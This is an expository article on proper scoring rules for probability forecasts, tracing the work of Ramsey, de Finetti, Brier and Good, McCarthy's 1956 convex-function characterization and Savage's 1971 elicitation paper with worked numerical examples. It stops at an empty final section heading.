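# McCarthy's 1956 and Savage's 1971 characterizations of proper scoring rules

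## Paying forecasters for honest probabilities before 1956

A proper scoring rule is a way to pay or grade a forecaster so that she can expect to do best by reporting the probabilities she really holds. Meteorologists use such rules to grade rain forecasts, and statisticians use them to elicit experts' opinions and compare forecasting methods. In a two-page note in 1956, the American mathematician John McCarthy stated that these rules correspond to convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the line segment joining any two of their points. The statistician Leonard Savage reached the same correspondence in 1971, starting from the problem of finding out what another person believes. Both results build on the older idea that a probability can measure one person's belief, and on two scoring rules from the early 1950s.

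### Probability as a person's belief

A 0.7 probability of rain tomorrow can be a frequency, meaning that it rains on seven out of ten days like this one. It can also be a personal (or subjective) probability, which is one person's degree of belief in an event, as shown by the bets or choices they would make. Two people can hold different personal probabilities for the same event, and people can hold them for events that will never recur.

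For talk of an honest probability to be meaningful, there has to be some way of attaching a number to a belief. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by how far a person would act on it. He rejected strength of feeling as the measure because people often feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted. In one of his examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks, without being sure, that she is on the right road, and sees someone across the fields whom she could ask. Suppose arriving at the right place is worth r to her, arriving at the wrong one is worth w, and f is the disadvantage to her of the longest detour she would accept in order to ask. Her degree of belief that she is on the right road is then 1 − f/(r − w). If r − w is 10 and f is 3, her degree of belief is 0.7.

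The usual way to measure a belief was to offer a bet and look for the lowest odds the person would take. Ramsey thought this method sound in principle but inexact in practice, because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, some people like gambling and others hate it, and the offer of a bet may itself change the person's opinion. He instead used preferences between whole courses of events. Suppose a person is indifferent between having α for certain and having β if an event occurs and γ if it does not. Her degree of belief in the event is then (α − γ)/(β − γ), where the letters in the formula stand for how much she values each prospect. Ramsey first constructed this scale of value from choices involving a proposition that she believes to degree one half and whose truth she does not care about for its own sake.

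Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician working independently in the same decade, used a method closer to an ordinary bet. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, illustrate it with a man who must name a price for a ticket that pays $100 if some event happens. The other party may then sell him the ticket or buy it from him at that price. If his probability is 0.25, he names $25, because at $10 he might have to sell too low and at $40 he might have to buy too high. His prices for different tickets must also be consistent. Someone who prices one-dollar tickets on rain and on no rain at 60 cents each can be made to buy both, paying $1.20 for a certain dollar. Ramsey and de Finetti proved that a person avoids every such sure loss exactly when the prices obey the ordinary laws of probability for finitely many events. The argument assumes that money's value is proportional to its amount,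 so the stakes must be small relative to the person's wealth.

In *Psychological Probabilities*, an outline for a talk to the Econometric Society, Savage (1949) distrusted answers to questions that have no practical meaning for the person answering. Instead of asking people what they think, he preferred to offer a choice between a dollar if A happens and a dollar if B happens. Someone who chooses the first thinks A is at least as likely as B. Turning these comparisons into numerical probabilities requires events finely graded in likelihood, and Savage noted that a coin the person regards as fair would supply them. If a forecaster thinks 100 tickets in a drum are equally likely to be drawn, and is indifferent between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if one of 70 chosen tickets is drawn, her personal probability of rain is 0.7.

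Savage published the full theory in 1954, in the first edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*. It starts with states of the world, consequences, and acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each state. In Pawitan and Lee's example of a horse race, the states are the possible winners and the acts are the bets. Savage proposed seven postulates about a person's preferences among acts. One, the sure-thing principle, requires that when two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states should not affect the choice between them. A person whose preferences satisfy the postulates behaves as if she had a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence, and chose the act with the highest expected utility. The theory avoids Ramsey's difficulty about money because it does not assume that money and utility move together.

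None of these methods is a quick way to learn what a particular forecaster thinks about tomorrow. The drum of tickets requires a series of choices for each event, and de Finetti's price requires a second party who will trade in either direction. Savage saw another problem with betting. When bets are small, utility is roughly proportional to money, but the person has little reason to think hard. Large bets require knowledge of her utility function, which is very difficult to measure. A scoring rule is quicker because the forecaster states her probability outright. Her payment depends on what she states, so she has a reason to take the question seriously.

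### Proper and improper rules

Suppose that exactly one of n outcomes will occur. The forecaster's personal probabilities are p = (p₁, …, pₙ), non-negative numbers that sum to one. She reports a list q = (q₁, …, qₙ), which may or may not be the same list. A scoring rule fixes her payment S(q, i) from the report q and the outcome i, and higher payments are better. Border, in *Convexity and incentive design*, a set of lecture notes from 2019, calls a rule proper if, for every p and every q,

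p₁S(p, 1) + … + pₙS(p, n) ≥ p₁S(q, 1) + … + pₙS(q, n).

Both sides are averages taken with her real probabilities p. On the left she reports p and on the right she reports q, so the inequality means that no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. A rule is strictly proper if the left side is strictly larger whenever q differs from p. Strictness matters because, as Border remarks, a rule that pays the same amount whatever happens is proper but gives the forecaster no reason to tell the truth. Multiplying a rule by a positive number or adding a fixed sum keeps it proper or strictly proper, so the payer can choose the stakes. The definition assumes that the forecaster cares only about her expected payment, so Ramsey's doubts about money bets also apply to scoring rules.

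Perhaps the simplest payment rule does not reward honest reporting. Suppose a forecaster reports probability q of rain and is paid q if it rains and 1 − q if it stays dry. If she believes the probability of rain is 0.7, her expected payment is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1, so she should claim to be certain of rain. More generally, she should report 1 if she believes the probability is above one half and 0 if she believes it is below. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the same failure as an exercise, in terms of the absolute difference between forecast and outcome.

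Squaring the difference fixes the rule. If X is 1 when it rains and 0 when it does not, the payment for reporting probability q becomes 1 − (X − q)². For the same forecaster, who believes the chance of rain is 0.7, the expected payment is 1 − 0.7(1 − q)² − 0.3q², which simplifies to 0.79 − (q − 0.7)². Her expected payment is therefore highest only when she reports 0.7.

| Reported probability of rain | Expected payment, linear rule | Expected payment, quadratic rule |
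|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

An honest report earns the highest expected payment, but reports close to it earn almost as much. If each unit of score is worth a dollar, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.8 loses only one cent in expectation. Savage had the same worry about small stakes.

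An honest forecaster's expected score depends only on her beliefs, p. This expected score is the value function G(p), the left side of the inequality above. When there are only two outcomes, rain and dry weather, p can be a single number, the probability of rain. The quadratic rule then has the value function G(p) = 1 − p + p², so she expects a score of 1 if she is certain either way and 0.75 if she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely.

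This curve, 1 − p + p², is strictly convex because the straight line joining any two of its points lies above the curve between them. A function that is convex but not strictly convex may also run along such a line, as a straight line itself does. A subgradient is the slope of a line that touches a convex function at a point and never rises above it. At p = 0.7, the line 0.51 + 0.4p touches the curve, and everywhere else it lies below by (p − 0.7)², so the subgradient there is 0.4. Where a curve is smooth, the subgradient is the ordinary slope. At a sharp corner, many lines fit underneath, and the slope of each is a subgradient.

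### Brier's rule and Good's rule

Weather forecasters had been attaching rough probabilities to their predictions since at least 1905, when W. E. Cooke began doing so in Western Australia. Border recounts that an American official, E. B. Garriott, replied that the public wanted its forecasts "expressed concisely and in unequivocal terms." By mid-century the United States Weather Bureau faced the problem of how to grade its forecasters. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that existing grading systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". Working out which forecast will score well is often easier than predicting the weather. Brier wanted a system that would not influence forecasters in any undesirable way, and thought this was possible when forecasts were given as probabilities.

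For each forecast, his score squares the difference between the probability given to each category and what happened (1 for the category that occurred, 0 for the others), then adds up the squares. These sums are averaged over all the forecasts. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. When the only categories are rain and no rain, the score for one forecast is 2(X − q)². Subtracting half of this from 1 gives the quadratic rule in the table.

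Brier illustrated the score with ten real forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.19. Giving a 0.3 probability of rain every time would have scored 0.42, and giving 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. The Bureau's Short Range Forecast Development Section had already been using the score for several months on forecasts of precipitation over six-hour periods. Brier attributed some of the early criticism to forecasters' disillusionment at finding how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence.

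What he proved is narrower than what he wanted. If a forecaster must give the same forecast on every occasion, Brier observed, the best one to give is the list of frequencies with which the categories turn out to occur. Writing f for the constant forecast and p for those frequencies, the average score works out as

(f₁ − p₁)² + … + (fᵣ − pᵣ)² + 1 − (p₁² + … + pᵣ²),

which is smallest when f equals p. But these frequencies belong to a finished series, and Brier acknowledged that the forecaster does not know them in advance. Honesty about a single day is a matter of her own probabilities for that day. On this point he appealed to experience: a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them will soon learn that "he is fooling nobody but himself".

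Brier had the right rule and nearly all of the proof. The short missing step is to treat p in the formula as the forecaster's personal probabilities for one occasion. The same algebra then gives her expected score, and her honest probabilities are the unique best report. Brier did not write this down, which may be why Border finds his argument hard to follow, though Border notes that people generally credit Brier with the first strictly proper rule. Ziegel, in the lecture slides *Proper scoring rules*, gives Brier more credit, saying he showed that nobody can game the quadratic score when there are two outcomes.

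The British statistician I. J. Good derived another rule from the theory of rational behaviour. His *Rational Decisions* (1952), based on a September 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, proposed a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately and connected it with information theory. The forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred: S(q, i) = ln qᵢ. Border credits Good with proving this rule strictly proper.

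A standard proof first supposes that all the probabilities are positive. Reporting q instead of her honest probabilities p changes the forecaster's expected score by the sum of pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) over the outcomes. The logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. The sum is therefore at most the sum of the differences qᵢ − pᵢ, which is zero because both lists add up to one. So no report has a higher expected score than p, and any report different from p has a strictly lower one. The result also holds when she thinks some outcomes are impossible, though the proof then needs a little extra care.

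Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster who believes rain has a probability of 0.7 expects a score of about −0.61 if she says so and about −0.76 if she says 0.9. If she claims certainty, her expected score is minus infinity, because she believes there is a 30 per cent chance of an outcome that would score the logarithm of zero. The scores are never positive, but a payer can add a fixed sum. Under the quadratic rule, the same false claim of certainty lowered her expected score by only 0.09.

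Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term "proper" to a 1968 article by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, and the idea at least as far back as Good.

Both rules reward honesty, but they can rank forecasters differently. Suppose one forecaster gives sun, cloud and rain the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, another gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the sun comes out. Good's rule pays both the same, because the payment depends only on the probability given to what happened. Brier's score, where lower is better, is 0.5 for the first and 0.375 for the second. Gneiting and Raftery note that the sum of two strictly proper rules is also strictly proper, so mixing Brier's rule and Good's in different proportions gives infinitely many others. Neither man's argument showed whether such mixtures were the only proper rules, or how to recognize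 a proper rule without a separate proof for each one. In 1956 it was still an open question what all proper rules have in common.

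## McCarthy's 1956 note: honest payments as slopes of a convex function

McCarthy answered this question in *Measures of the Value of Information*, a note on pages 654 and 655 of volume 42 of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, submitted it to the journal. McCarthy imagined a client who pays a weather forecaster according to the probabilities she states and the weather that follows. The client wants her to state her real probabilities and to gather as much information as he would in her place. McCarthy's theorem about convex functions addresses the first aim.

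### The theorem and its proof

The line 0.51 + 0.4p from the previous section, which touches the quadratic rule's value function at p = 0.7, illustrates the idea for two outcomes. Its height at p = 1 is 0.91, the payment for reporting 0.7 if it rains, and its height at p = 0 is 0.51, the payment for the same report if it stays dry. In between, its height at p is the payment that someone who believes p can expect from reporting 0.7. Each report therefore selects one line, and each line lies below the curve except where it touches. A forecaster who believes 0.7 wants the line that is highest at p = 0.7, which is the one that touches the curve there, and she gets it by reporting 0.7.

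For any number of outcomes, the theorem concerns a function f of lists x = (x₁, …, xₙ) of non-negative numbers, which need not sum to one. A scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when some f meets these conditions:

- f is convex, and strictly convex on the probability simplex, the set of all lists of non-negative probabilities that sum to one.
- f is homogeneous of degree one, so doubling every number in the list doubles f, and in general f(λx) = λf(x) for every positive λ.
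- For every report q, the payments S(q, 1), …, S(q, n) are a subgradient of f at q. With several variables, a flat surface replaces the touching line, and a subgradient is the list of its slopes.

On the simplex, f is the value function G. Border says McCarthy stated "more or less" this result and gave no proof. A. D. Hendrickson and R. J. Buehler published a full proof, which also covers infinitely many outcomes, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971). Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2011), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces*, and Forbes (2012), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, also credit McCarthy with the statement and Hendrickson and Buehler with the proof.

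When there are finitely many outcomes and all payments are finite, the proof is short. Write

L_q(x) = x₁S(q, 1) + … + xₙS(q, n).

If p is a list of probabilities, L_q(p) is the expected score of a forecaster who believes p and reports q.

Suppose first that the rule is strictly proper. Take a list x with a positive total λ, and let p be the probabilities x/λ. Define f(x) = λG(p), and set f to zero when every number in the list is zero. This makes f homogeneous. Since no report beats honesty,

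f(x) = λL_p(p) ≥ λL_q(p) = L_q(x),

with equality only when q = p. So L_q never rises above f and touches it at q, which makes the payments a subgradient there. At every x, f is the largest of the linear functions L_q, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. To see that it is strictly convex on the simplex, take a point m between two different points a and b of the simplex. L_m lies strictly below f at both a and b, but meets f at m. The straight line joining the graph of f at a and b must then pass strictly above f(m).

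Now suppose instead that f has the required properties and the payments are its subgradients. The surface touching f at q has height f(q) + L_q(x) − L_q(q) at x, and this is never more than f(x). Setting x = 2q gives f(q) ≥ L_q(q), because homogeneity makes f(2q) equal to 2f(q). Setting x = q/2 gives the opposite inequality. Hence f(q) = L_q(q), and the touching surface is simply L_q(x). For a forecaster who believes p, this means

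L_q(p) ≤ f(p) = L_p(p),

so no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. If a dishonest report q did equally well, f and L_q would meet at both p and q. Strict convexity would then put f below L_q halfway between them, which is impossible.

### Why the function must be homogeneous

The proof needs f to be defined for lists that don't sum to one, even though probabilities always do. The first half works on the simplex alone, but the second half needs f(q) = L_q(q), which comes from comparing q with 2q and q/2, and neither of those is a list of probabilities. If f is defined only on the simplex, it can have extra subgradients, and payments taken from these may reward lying.

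The extra subgradients arise because adding the same amount to the payment for every outcome doesn't change the slope along the simplex. Moving from one list of probabilities to another raises some entries and lowers others by the same total, so the added amount cancels out. But the forecaster still receives that amount, so if it depends on her report, she has a reason to choose the report that makes it largest.

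Brier's rule is a good example. The sum of squares p₁² + … + pₙ² is strictly convex, and its ordinary gradient at q has entries 2qᵢ. Paying 2qᵢ, however, is just double the linear rule from the previous section, which leads forecasters to claim certainty. The homogeneous version of the function is

f(p) = (p₁² + … + pₙ²)/(p₁ + … + pₙ).

It has the same values on the simplex, but its gradient there has entries 2pᵢ − (p₁² + … + pₙ²). The client therefore pays 2qᵢ minus the sum of the squares of the reported probabilities, which equals one minus Brier's score.

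Suppose the forecaster's probabilities for rain, cloud and sun are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Report (rain, cloud, sun) | Expected payment from 2qᵢ alone | Deduction | Expected payment after deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (honest) | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The deduction keeps the forecaster from gaining by exaggerating her confidence, because exaggerating raises the deduction by more than it raises the rest of her expected payment. The 0.06 she loses by reporting (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is the sum of the squared differences between that report and her beliefs. A later formula, which Gneiting and Raftery use, builds the deduction into the payment and so needs a function defined only on the simplex.

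Choosing a suitable f and taking its slopes gives a proper rule. One example from Dawid and colleagues is the spherical rule, which they credit to Good. Its f is the length of the list, √(x₁² + … + xₙ²), and its payment is qᵢ divided by the length of q. The same forecaster expects about 0.616 from reporting honestly and 0.585 from reporting (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). For Good's logarithmic rule, f is the sum of xᵢ ln(xᵢ/t), where t is the total of the list. Its payments can be minus infinity, so the simplest way to fit it into the theorem is to allow only positive probabilities, as Dawid and colleagues do.

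They also derive a test for smooth rules. They extend the rule to lists that do not sum to one by dividing each list by its total before scoring it. If the rule is proper, raising the number for cloud must change the payment for rain at the same rate as raising the number for rain changes the payment for cloud. The linear rule fails this test. If x₁ and x₂ are the numbers for rain and cloud and t is the list's total, raising x₂ lowers the payment for rain at the rate x₁/t², and raising x₁ lowers the payment for cloud at the rate x₂/t². These rates differ unless x₁ and x₂ are equal. A rule that passes the test still needs a convex f to be proper.

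### Selling the forecaster the business

McCarthy's second aim was to get the forecaster to do the right amount of work. McCarthy (1981) explained this part of the note in a letter to Martin Shubik, an economist at Yale. The client has a business whose profit depends on an action and on the weather. Before reporting her probabilities, the forecaster can perform experiments, each at some cost to herself. The client wants her to perform exactly the experiments he would perform if he bore her costs and kept the profits. McCarthy's solution was to sell her the business and add a side bet on the weather that is fair at the prior probabilities, those held before any experiment.

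Suppose the business is a farm. Harvesting now earns 60 in any weather. Waiting earns 0 if it rains, 80 if it is cloudy and 100 if it is sunny. The prior probabilities of rain, cloud and sun are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. One possible side bet pays the forecaster 15 if it rains and costs her 5 if it is cloudy and 25 if it is sunny.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun | Average at the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest now | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
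| Wait | 0 | 80 | 100 | 45 |
| Act on a perfect test | 60 | 80 | 100 | 75 |
| Side bet | 15 | −5 | −25 | 0 |
| Harvest now, with side bet | 75 | 55 | 35 | 60 |
| Act on a perfect test, with side bet | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

With no further information, the owner should harvest now for 60. A perfect test of tomorrow's weather raises the average profit to 75, a gain of 15 for someone who owns the whole business but only 7.5 for a forecaster with a half share. If the forecaster has to pay 10 for the test herself, she won't run it, even though it is worth more than it costs. Savage later read the note as a proposal for business shares, which give the forecaster a fraction of the profit or loss from decisions based on her reported probabilities. A half share can keep her honest, but it gives her too little reason to investigate unless the client also pays half the cost.

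The side bet does not change either figure. Its payments depend only on the weather, so her report cannot affect them. An experiment cannot raise the bet's expected value in advance, because the probabilities she might hold afterwards average out to the prior. In this example, the bet also gives an informed owner the same income whatever the weather. A bet that was unfair at the prior would not change her incentives either, but it would act as a hidden change in the price of the business, which McCarthy left to bargaining.

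The sale also fits the theorem. If the farmer always takes the best action for the reported probabilities, the forecaster's value function is the larger of 60 and 80p₂ + 100p₃, where p₂ and p₃ are her probabilities of cloud and sun. This function is convex, so the sale is a proper scoring rule. It is not strictly proper, because a false report that leads to the same action does not change her payment. The value of an experiment is the average of the value function after it minus the value function before it, and this is never negative because the function is convex. For the perfect test it is 75 − 60 = 15. The side bet adds a linear function that equals zero at the prior, so it does not change this difference.

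A strictly proper rule can therefore ensure honest forecasts and still reward the wrong experiments. On this farm, a test that only tells rain from dry weather is also worth 15, because waiting is the best action in both cloudy and sunny weather. The farmer would pay nothing extra to tell cloud from sun. But under the three-outcome quadratic rule, the rain test raises the forecaster's expected score from 0.375 to 0.75, and the perfect test raises it to 1. With high enough stakes, she would spend money to tell cloud from sun, even though that is useless to the farmer.

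Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study a related problem in which an expert must predict the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow, and can flip it today as many times as she likes at a fixed cost per flip. Every proper rule leads her to report her true estimate, but some give her more reason than others to refine it. Neyman and colleagues define an index for each rule and prove that it measures the expected error of her estimate. McCarthy's client, by contrast, wants only the experiments that are worth their cost to his business, which may be few.

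In the letter, McCarthy also described a more general conjecture. He thought that when the result of a business depends entirely on one contractor, the only way to motivate him fully is to sell him the business. This fails if the contractor cannot afford to buy it. If the result also depends on the owner's efforts, McCarthy expected theorems showing that the two cannot in general earn as much as they would if they were one person. At the other extreme, if the owner can specify and check the work, he can simply pay for it. McCarthy called these ideas "programmatic" and had no precise theorems.

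### Gleason's correction

McCarthy also told Shubik that the mathematician Andrew Gleason had found an error in the note that affected the case of two possible weathers. By then McCarthy had lost interest, and he "never understood exactly what was at issue."

The error Gleason found was likely the omission of a necessary condition, that there be at least three outcomes. According to Aczél and Ostrowski, in *On the Characterization of Shannon's Entropy by Shannon's Inequality*, McCarthy announced in his note that the logarithmic rule is the only proper one whose payment depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, apart from changes of scale and added constants. He credited the result to Gleason but gave no proof and left out this condition. Neither McCarthy's letter nor Aczél and Ostrowski's paper identifies the omission as the error Gleason found, so the match is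 an inference, though a close one.

The claim is false when there are only two outcomes. Aczél and Ostrowski give the counterexample of paying 2q − q², where q is the probability given to what happened. This equals 1 − (1 − q)², the quadratic rule for rain from the previous section. With two outcomes, each probability determines the other, so basing the payment on only one of them is hardly a restriction.

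A third outcome makes the difference, as a short argument in McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, shows. Let h(q) be the payment when the outcome that occurs had reported probability q, and suppose that h is smooth. Starting from an honest report, the forecaster could move a tiny amount of probability from the second outcome to the first. Since honesty is best, her expected gain on the first must equal her expected loss on the second:

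p₁h′(p₁) = p₂h′(p₂).

With three outcomes, p₁ and p₂ can be any two positive numbers whose sum is less than one, so p·h′(p) must equal the same constant a for every p between zero and one. Then h(p) is a·ln p plus a constant. With two outcomes, p₂ must be 1 − p₁, so the equation only links each probability to its complement. The quadratic rule satisfies it, since both sides are then 2p(1 − p).

McCutcheon credits this smooth version to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966. P. Fischer proved the result in 1972 without assuming that h is smooth, and Aczél and Ostrowski report that Gleason later sent one of them a correct proof. Aczél and Ostrowski's own proof first shows that h never falls as q rises. Such a function has a slope at almost every point, which is enough to start the argument. Aczél (1984), in *Measuring information beyond communication theory*, notes that requiring honesty for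 just one number of outcomes, provided it is greater than two, forces the logarithm. If the payment may also depend on which outcome occurs, the only extra freedom is a separate fixed sum for each outcome, which works like one of McCarthy's side bets.

McCutcheon argues that a rule should ignore the probabilities given to outcomes that did not occur. The example uses a coin that may be biased and a die that someone rolls only if the coin lands tails. Amy gives heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six the probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Beatrice gives 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. The quadratic rule still scores them differently, giving Amy 0.86 and Beatrice 0.865, because they disagree about the die.

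The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the logarithmic rule is too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities, which people seldom have good grounds for choosing between. Shuford and colleagues themselves thought the rule impossible to use in full, since nobody can give a student a score of minus infinity. McCutcheon replies that someone who gave the actual outcome a one-in-a-trillion chance loses only about 40 points when the logarithm has base 2, and that an infinite penalty is reasonable for someone who was certain and wrong.

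## Savage's 1971 derivation from the elicitation of personal expectations

Savage's *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* starts from a questioner who wants to know what another person believes, whereas McCarthy started from a client who needed forecasts for his business. The paper appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in December 1971, a month after Savage's sudden death on 1 November. Its first nine sections are mathematical, and the tenth discusses practical difficulties. A Japanese commentary that reproduces much of the tenth section, Sono's (2006) *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, traces the work to at least ten years of discussion with de Finetti.

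### De Finetti's quadratic penalty

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* why de Finetti came to distrust his method of asking people to price tickets on events. The other party chooses whether to buy or sell at the named price, so the person naming it can profit by guessing the other party's opinion. Someone who thinks a ticket is worth $25, but expects the other party to value it at $50, can name a price of $45 and hope to sell at a profit.

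In de Finetti's second method, which needs no opponent, a person announces a number q for an event and suffers a penalty of (X − q)², where X is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Her expected penalty is lowest when q equals her probability for the event. Meteorologists know this as Brier's rule, though de Finetti reported that he had "invented" it himself.

The penalty also reveals inconsistent opinions. Someone who announces 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain receives a total penalty of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 whatever happens, while announcing 0.5 for each gives 0.50. De Finetti proved that another list of numbers has a lower total penalty in every outcome exactly when the original list, used as prices, exposes the person to a sure loss. His proof is geometric. In this example, the two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the total penalty is the squared distance from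 the announced point to the one that occurs. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line between them, and the nearest point on that line, (0.5, 0.5), is closer to both outcomes.

Savage extended the method from this one penalty to other strictly proper rules, but he only sketched the argument that they also expose inconsistent opinions. Schervish and colleagues later proved this under mild conditions, including for conditional probabilities.

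### Selling shares at rising prices

A personal expectation is the average of an uncertain quantity's possible values, weighted by one person's probabilities. A probability is the special case in which the quantity is 1 if an event occurs and 0 otherwise.

Let X be the number of millimetres of rain that will fall on a town next month, and let one share pay a dollar per millimetre. The questioner offers small fractions of a share at rising prices. The respondent announces a number x and buys every fraction priced at up to x dollars per share. If her expectation of X is 40, she expects to gain on every fraction priced below $40 per share and lose on every fraction priced above that, so she does best to announce 40.

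Write J′(t) for the number of shares on offer at prices up to t. This number can only grow as t rises, so J is a function whose slope never falls, which makes it convex. A respondent who announces x receives J′(x) shares. If they all cost the top price, she would pay xJ′(x), but she saves J(x) by getting the earlier fractions more cheaply. Her income is therefore

J(x) + J′(x)(X − x),

apart from any fixed sum or fixed number of shares that the questioner adds whatever she announces. If her expectation is m, she expects J(x) + J′(x)(m − x), which is the height at m of the line that touches J at x. Announcing m itself would give her J(m), so her expected loss from announcing x is

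J(m) − J(x) − J′(x)(m − x).

This is the gap at m between the curve and the line touching it at x, and it is never negative because J is convex.

Suppose J(x) = x²/100. Each one-dollar rise in price then brings another 0.02 of a share onto the market. The table shows the choices of a respondent whose expectation is 40.

| Announced x | Shares bought | Total cost | Value to her | Expected income | Loss from not announcing 40 |
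|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | $4 | $16 | $12 | $4 |
| 30 | 0.6 | $9 | $24 | $15 | $1 |
| 40 | 0.8 | $16 | $32 | $16 | $0 |
| 50 | 1.0 | $25 | $40 | $15 | $1 |
| 60 | 1.2 | $36 | $48 | $12 | $4 |

If she announces 50, she buys an extra 0.2 of a share at an average price of $45. She pays $9 for something she thinks is worth $8, so she loses $1. If she announces 30, she passes up 0.2 of a share at an average price of $35, which also costs her $1.

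The converse also holds. Suppose a contract pays a fixed sum plus some number of shares, both depending on what the respondent announces. For each announcement, expected income is a straight line in m. If honest announcements are always best, J(m) is the height of the highest line at m, so J is convex, and the line for announcement x touches J at x. The number of shares is then a slope of J, so the contract amounts to a price schedule. If the schedule skips a range of prices, J is straight there and the respondent has no reason to distinguish between expectations within that range. A strictly proper rule therefore requires an offer in every interval of prices, however short.

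For a single event, every scoring rule has this form, because it has only two possible payments and a straight line can be drawn through any two points. The quadratic rule for rain spreads the shares evenly over prices from zero to one dollar. Good's logarithmic rule offers them at a density of 1/(p(1 − p)) at price p, which is 4 at fifty cents and about 101 at ninety-nine cents. This is why mistakes about near-certain events are so expensive under the logarithmic rule.

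### Several outcomes

With three or more possible outcomes, a touching plane takes the place of the touching line. Picture the probability simplex for rain, cloud and sun as a triangle, with certainty of each outcome at a corner, and a convex function G as a bowl above it. A report q selects the plane that touches the bowl above q. The payments are the heights of that plane above the three corners:

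S(q, i) = G(q) + G′ᵢ(q) − (q₁G′₁(q) + … + qₙG′ₙ(q)),

where G′₁(q), …, G′ₙ(q) are the slopes of the plane.

If G is the sum of the squared probabilities, a report of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) scores 0.62 for rain, 0.22 for cloud and 0.02 for sun. A forecaster whose real probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) expects a score of 0.48 from that report. She would expect 0.54, the value of G at her real probabilities, from an honest report, so the dishonest one lowers her expected score by 0.06.

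McCarthy's theorem gives the same payments. His function is homogeneous, so each touching plane passes through the origin and its slopes equal its heights at the corners of the simplex. Savage's formula subtracts the average slope, so it also works for a function defined only on the simplex, whose extra subgradients cause no problems.

Savage's approach also covers quantities such as rainfall, for which the questioner may want only an average. Under the price schedule, a respondent who is sure of 40 millimetres gives the same answer as one who assigns probability one half to 0 and one half to 80. Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010), in *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions*, give a related example in which the forecaster reports a whole distribution but pays a penalty equal to the squared distance between its average and the outcome. The rule is proper, but all distributions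 with the same average receive the same penalty.

### Every proper rule as a share in a business

In Section 7 of his paper, Savage showed that every proper scoring rule is a share in some business, real or fictional, and that every such share gives a proper rule, though not necessarily a strictly proper one. He credited McCarthy's note with a dramatic and radical form of this idea, in which the forecaster buys the whole business.

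A proper scoring rule S can be turned into a business by treating each possible report q as an action that earns a profit of S(q, i) if outcome i occurs. Because S is proper, the action with the highest expected profit under the reported probabilities is the one corresponding to the report. Conversely, if a manager always takes the action with the highest expected profit under the forecaster's report, the forecaster has no reason to give a false one, because it can only lead the manager to an action that she thinks is no better.

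A stallholder must decide what fraction s of the stall to fill with umbrellas. The umbrellas bring in 100s if it rains and nothing otherwise, and stocking them costs 50s² whatever the weather. If the probability of rain is p, stocking s = p maximizes expected profit. Suppose the stallholder stocks s = q when a forecaster reports q, and gives her 2 per cent of the profit or loss. She then receives 2qX − q², where X is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise. This equals X − (X − q)², and since she cannot influence X, her report affects only the penalty (X − q)², which is the quadratic rule.

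If the stallholder can only fill the stall or leave it empty, an honest forecaster expects the larger of 0 and 2p − 1. This function is straight on each side of one half, and Savage called such stretches "flat places". As on the farm in the previous section, a false report that leads to the same action as the true one doesn't lower her expectation, so the rule is only weakly proper.

The business model can also explain why some mistakes seem worse than others. If someone was fairly sure that the home team would win, a tie seems a smaller error than a defeat. Savage suspected that people think this way because they have in mind uses of sports forecasts in which they would lose less from a tie. He did not insist that every merit of a forecast is a matter of profit and loss, and the mathematical correspondence does not depend on it. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2007) gives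 the modern version, in which any decision problem, with its actions, outcomes and losses, yields a proper scoring rule.

A real share is harder to arrange. In Sono's extracts, Savage imagines an oil company that gives its geologist a small fraction of all profits and losses. The geologist has a reason to be honest only if the managers adopt her probabilities. She may also care more about appearing to deserve promotion than about deserving it, a problem that Savage noted affects every scoring rule for professional experts. In principle, though, the share works just as well without showing her an explicit table of payments.

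### Symmetric losses and the quadratic rule

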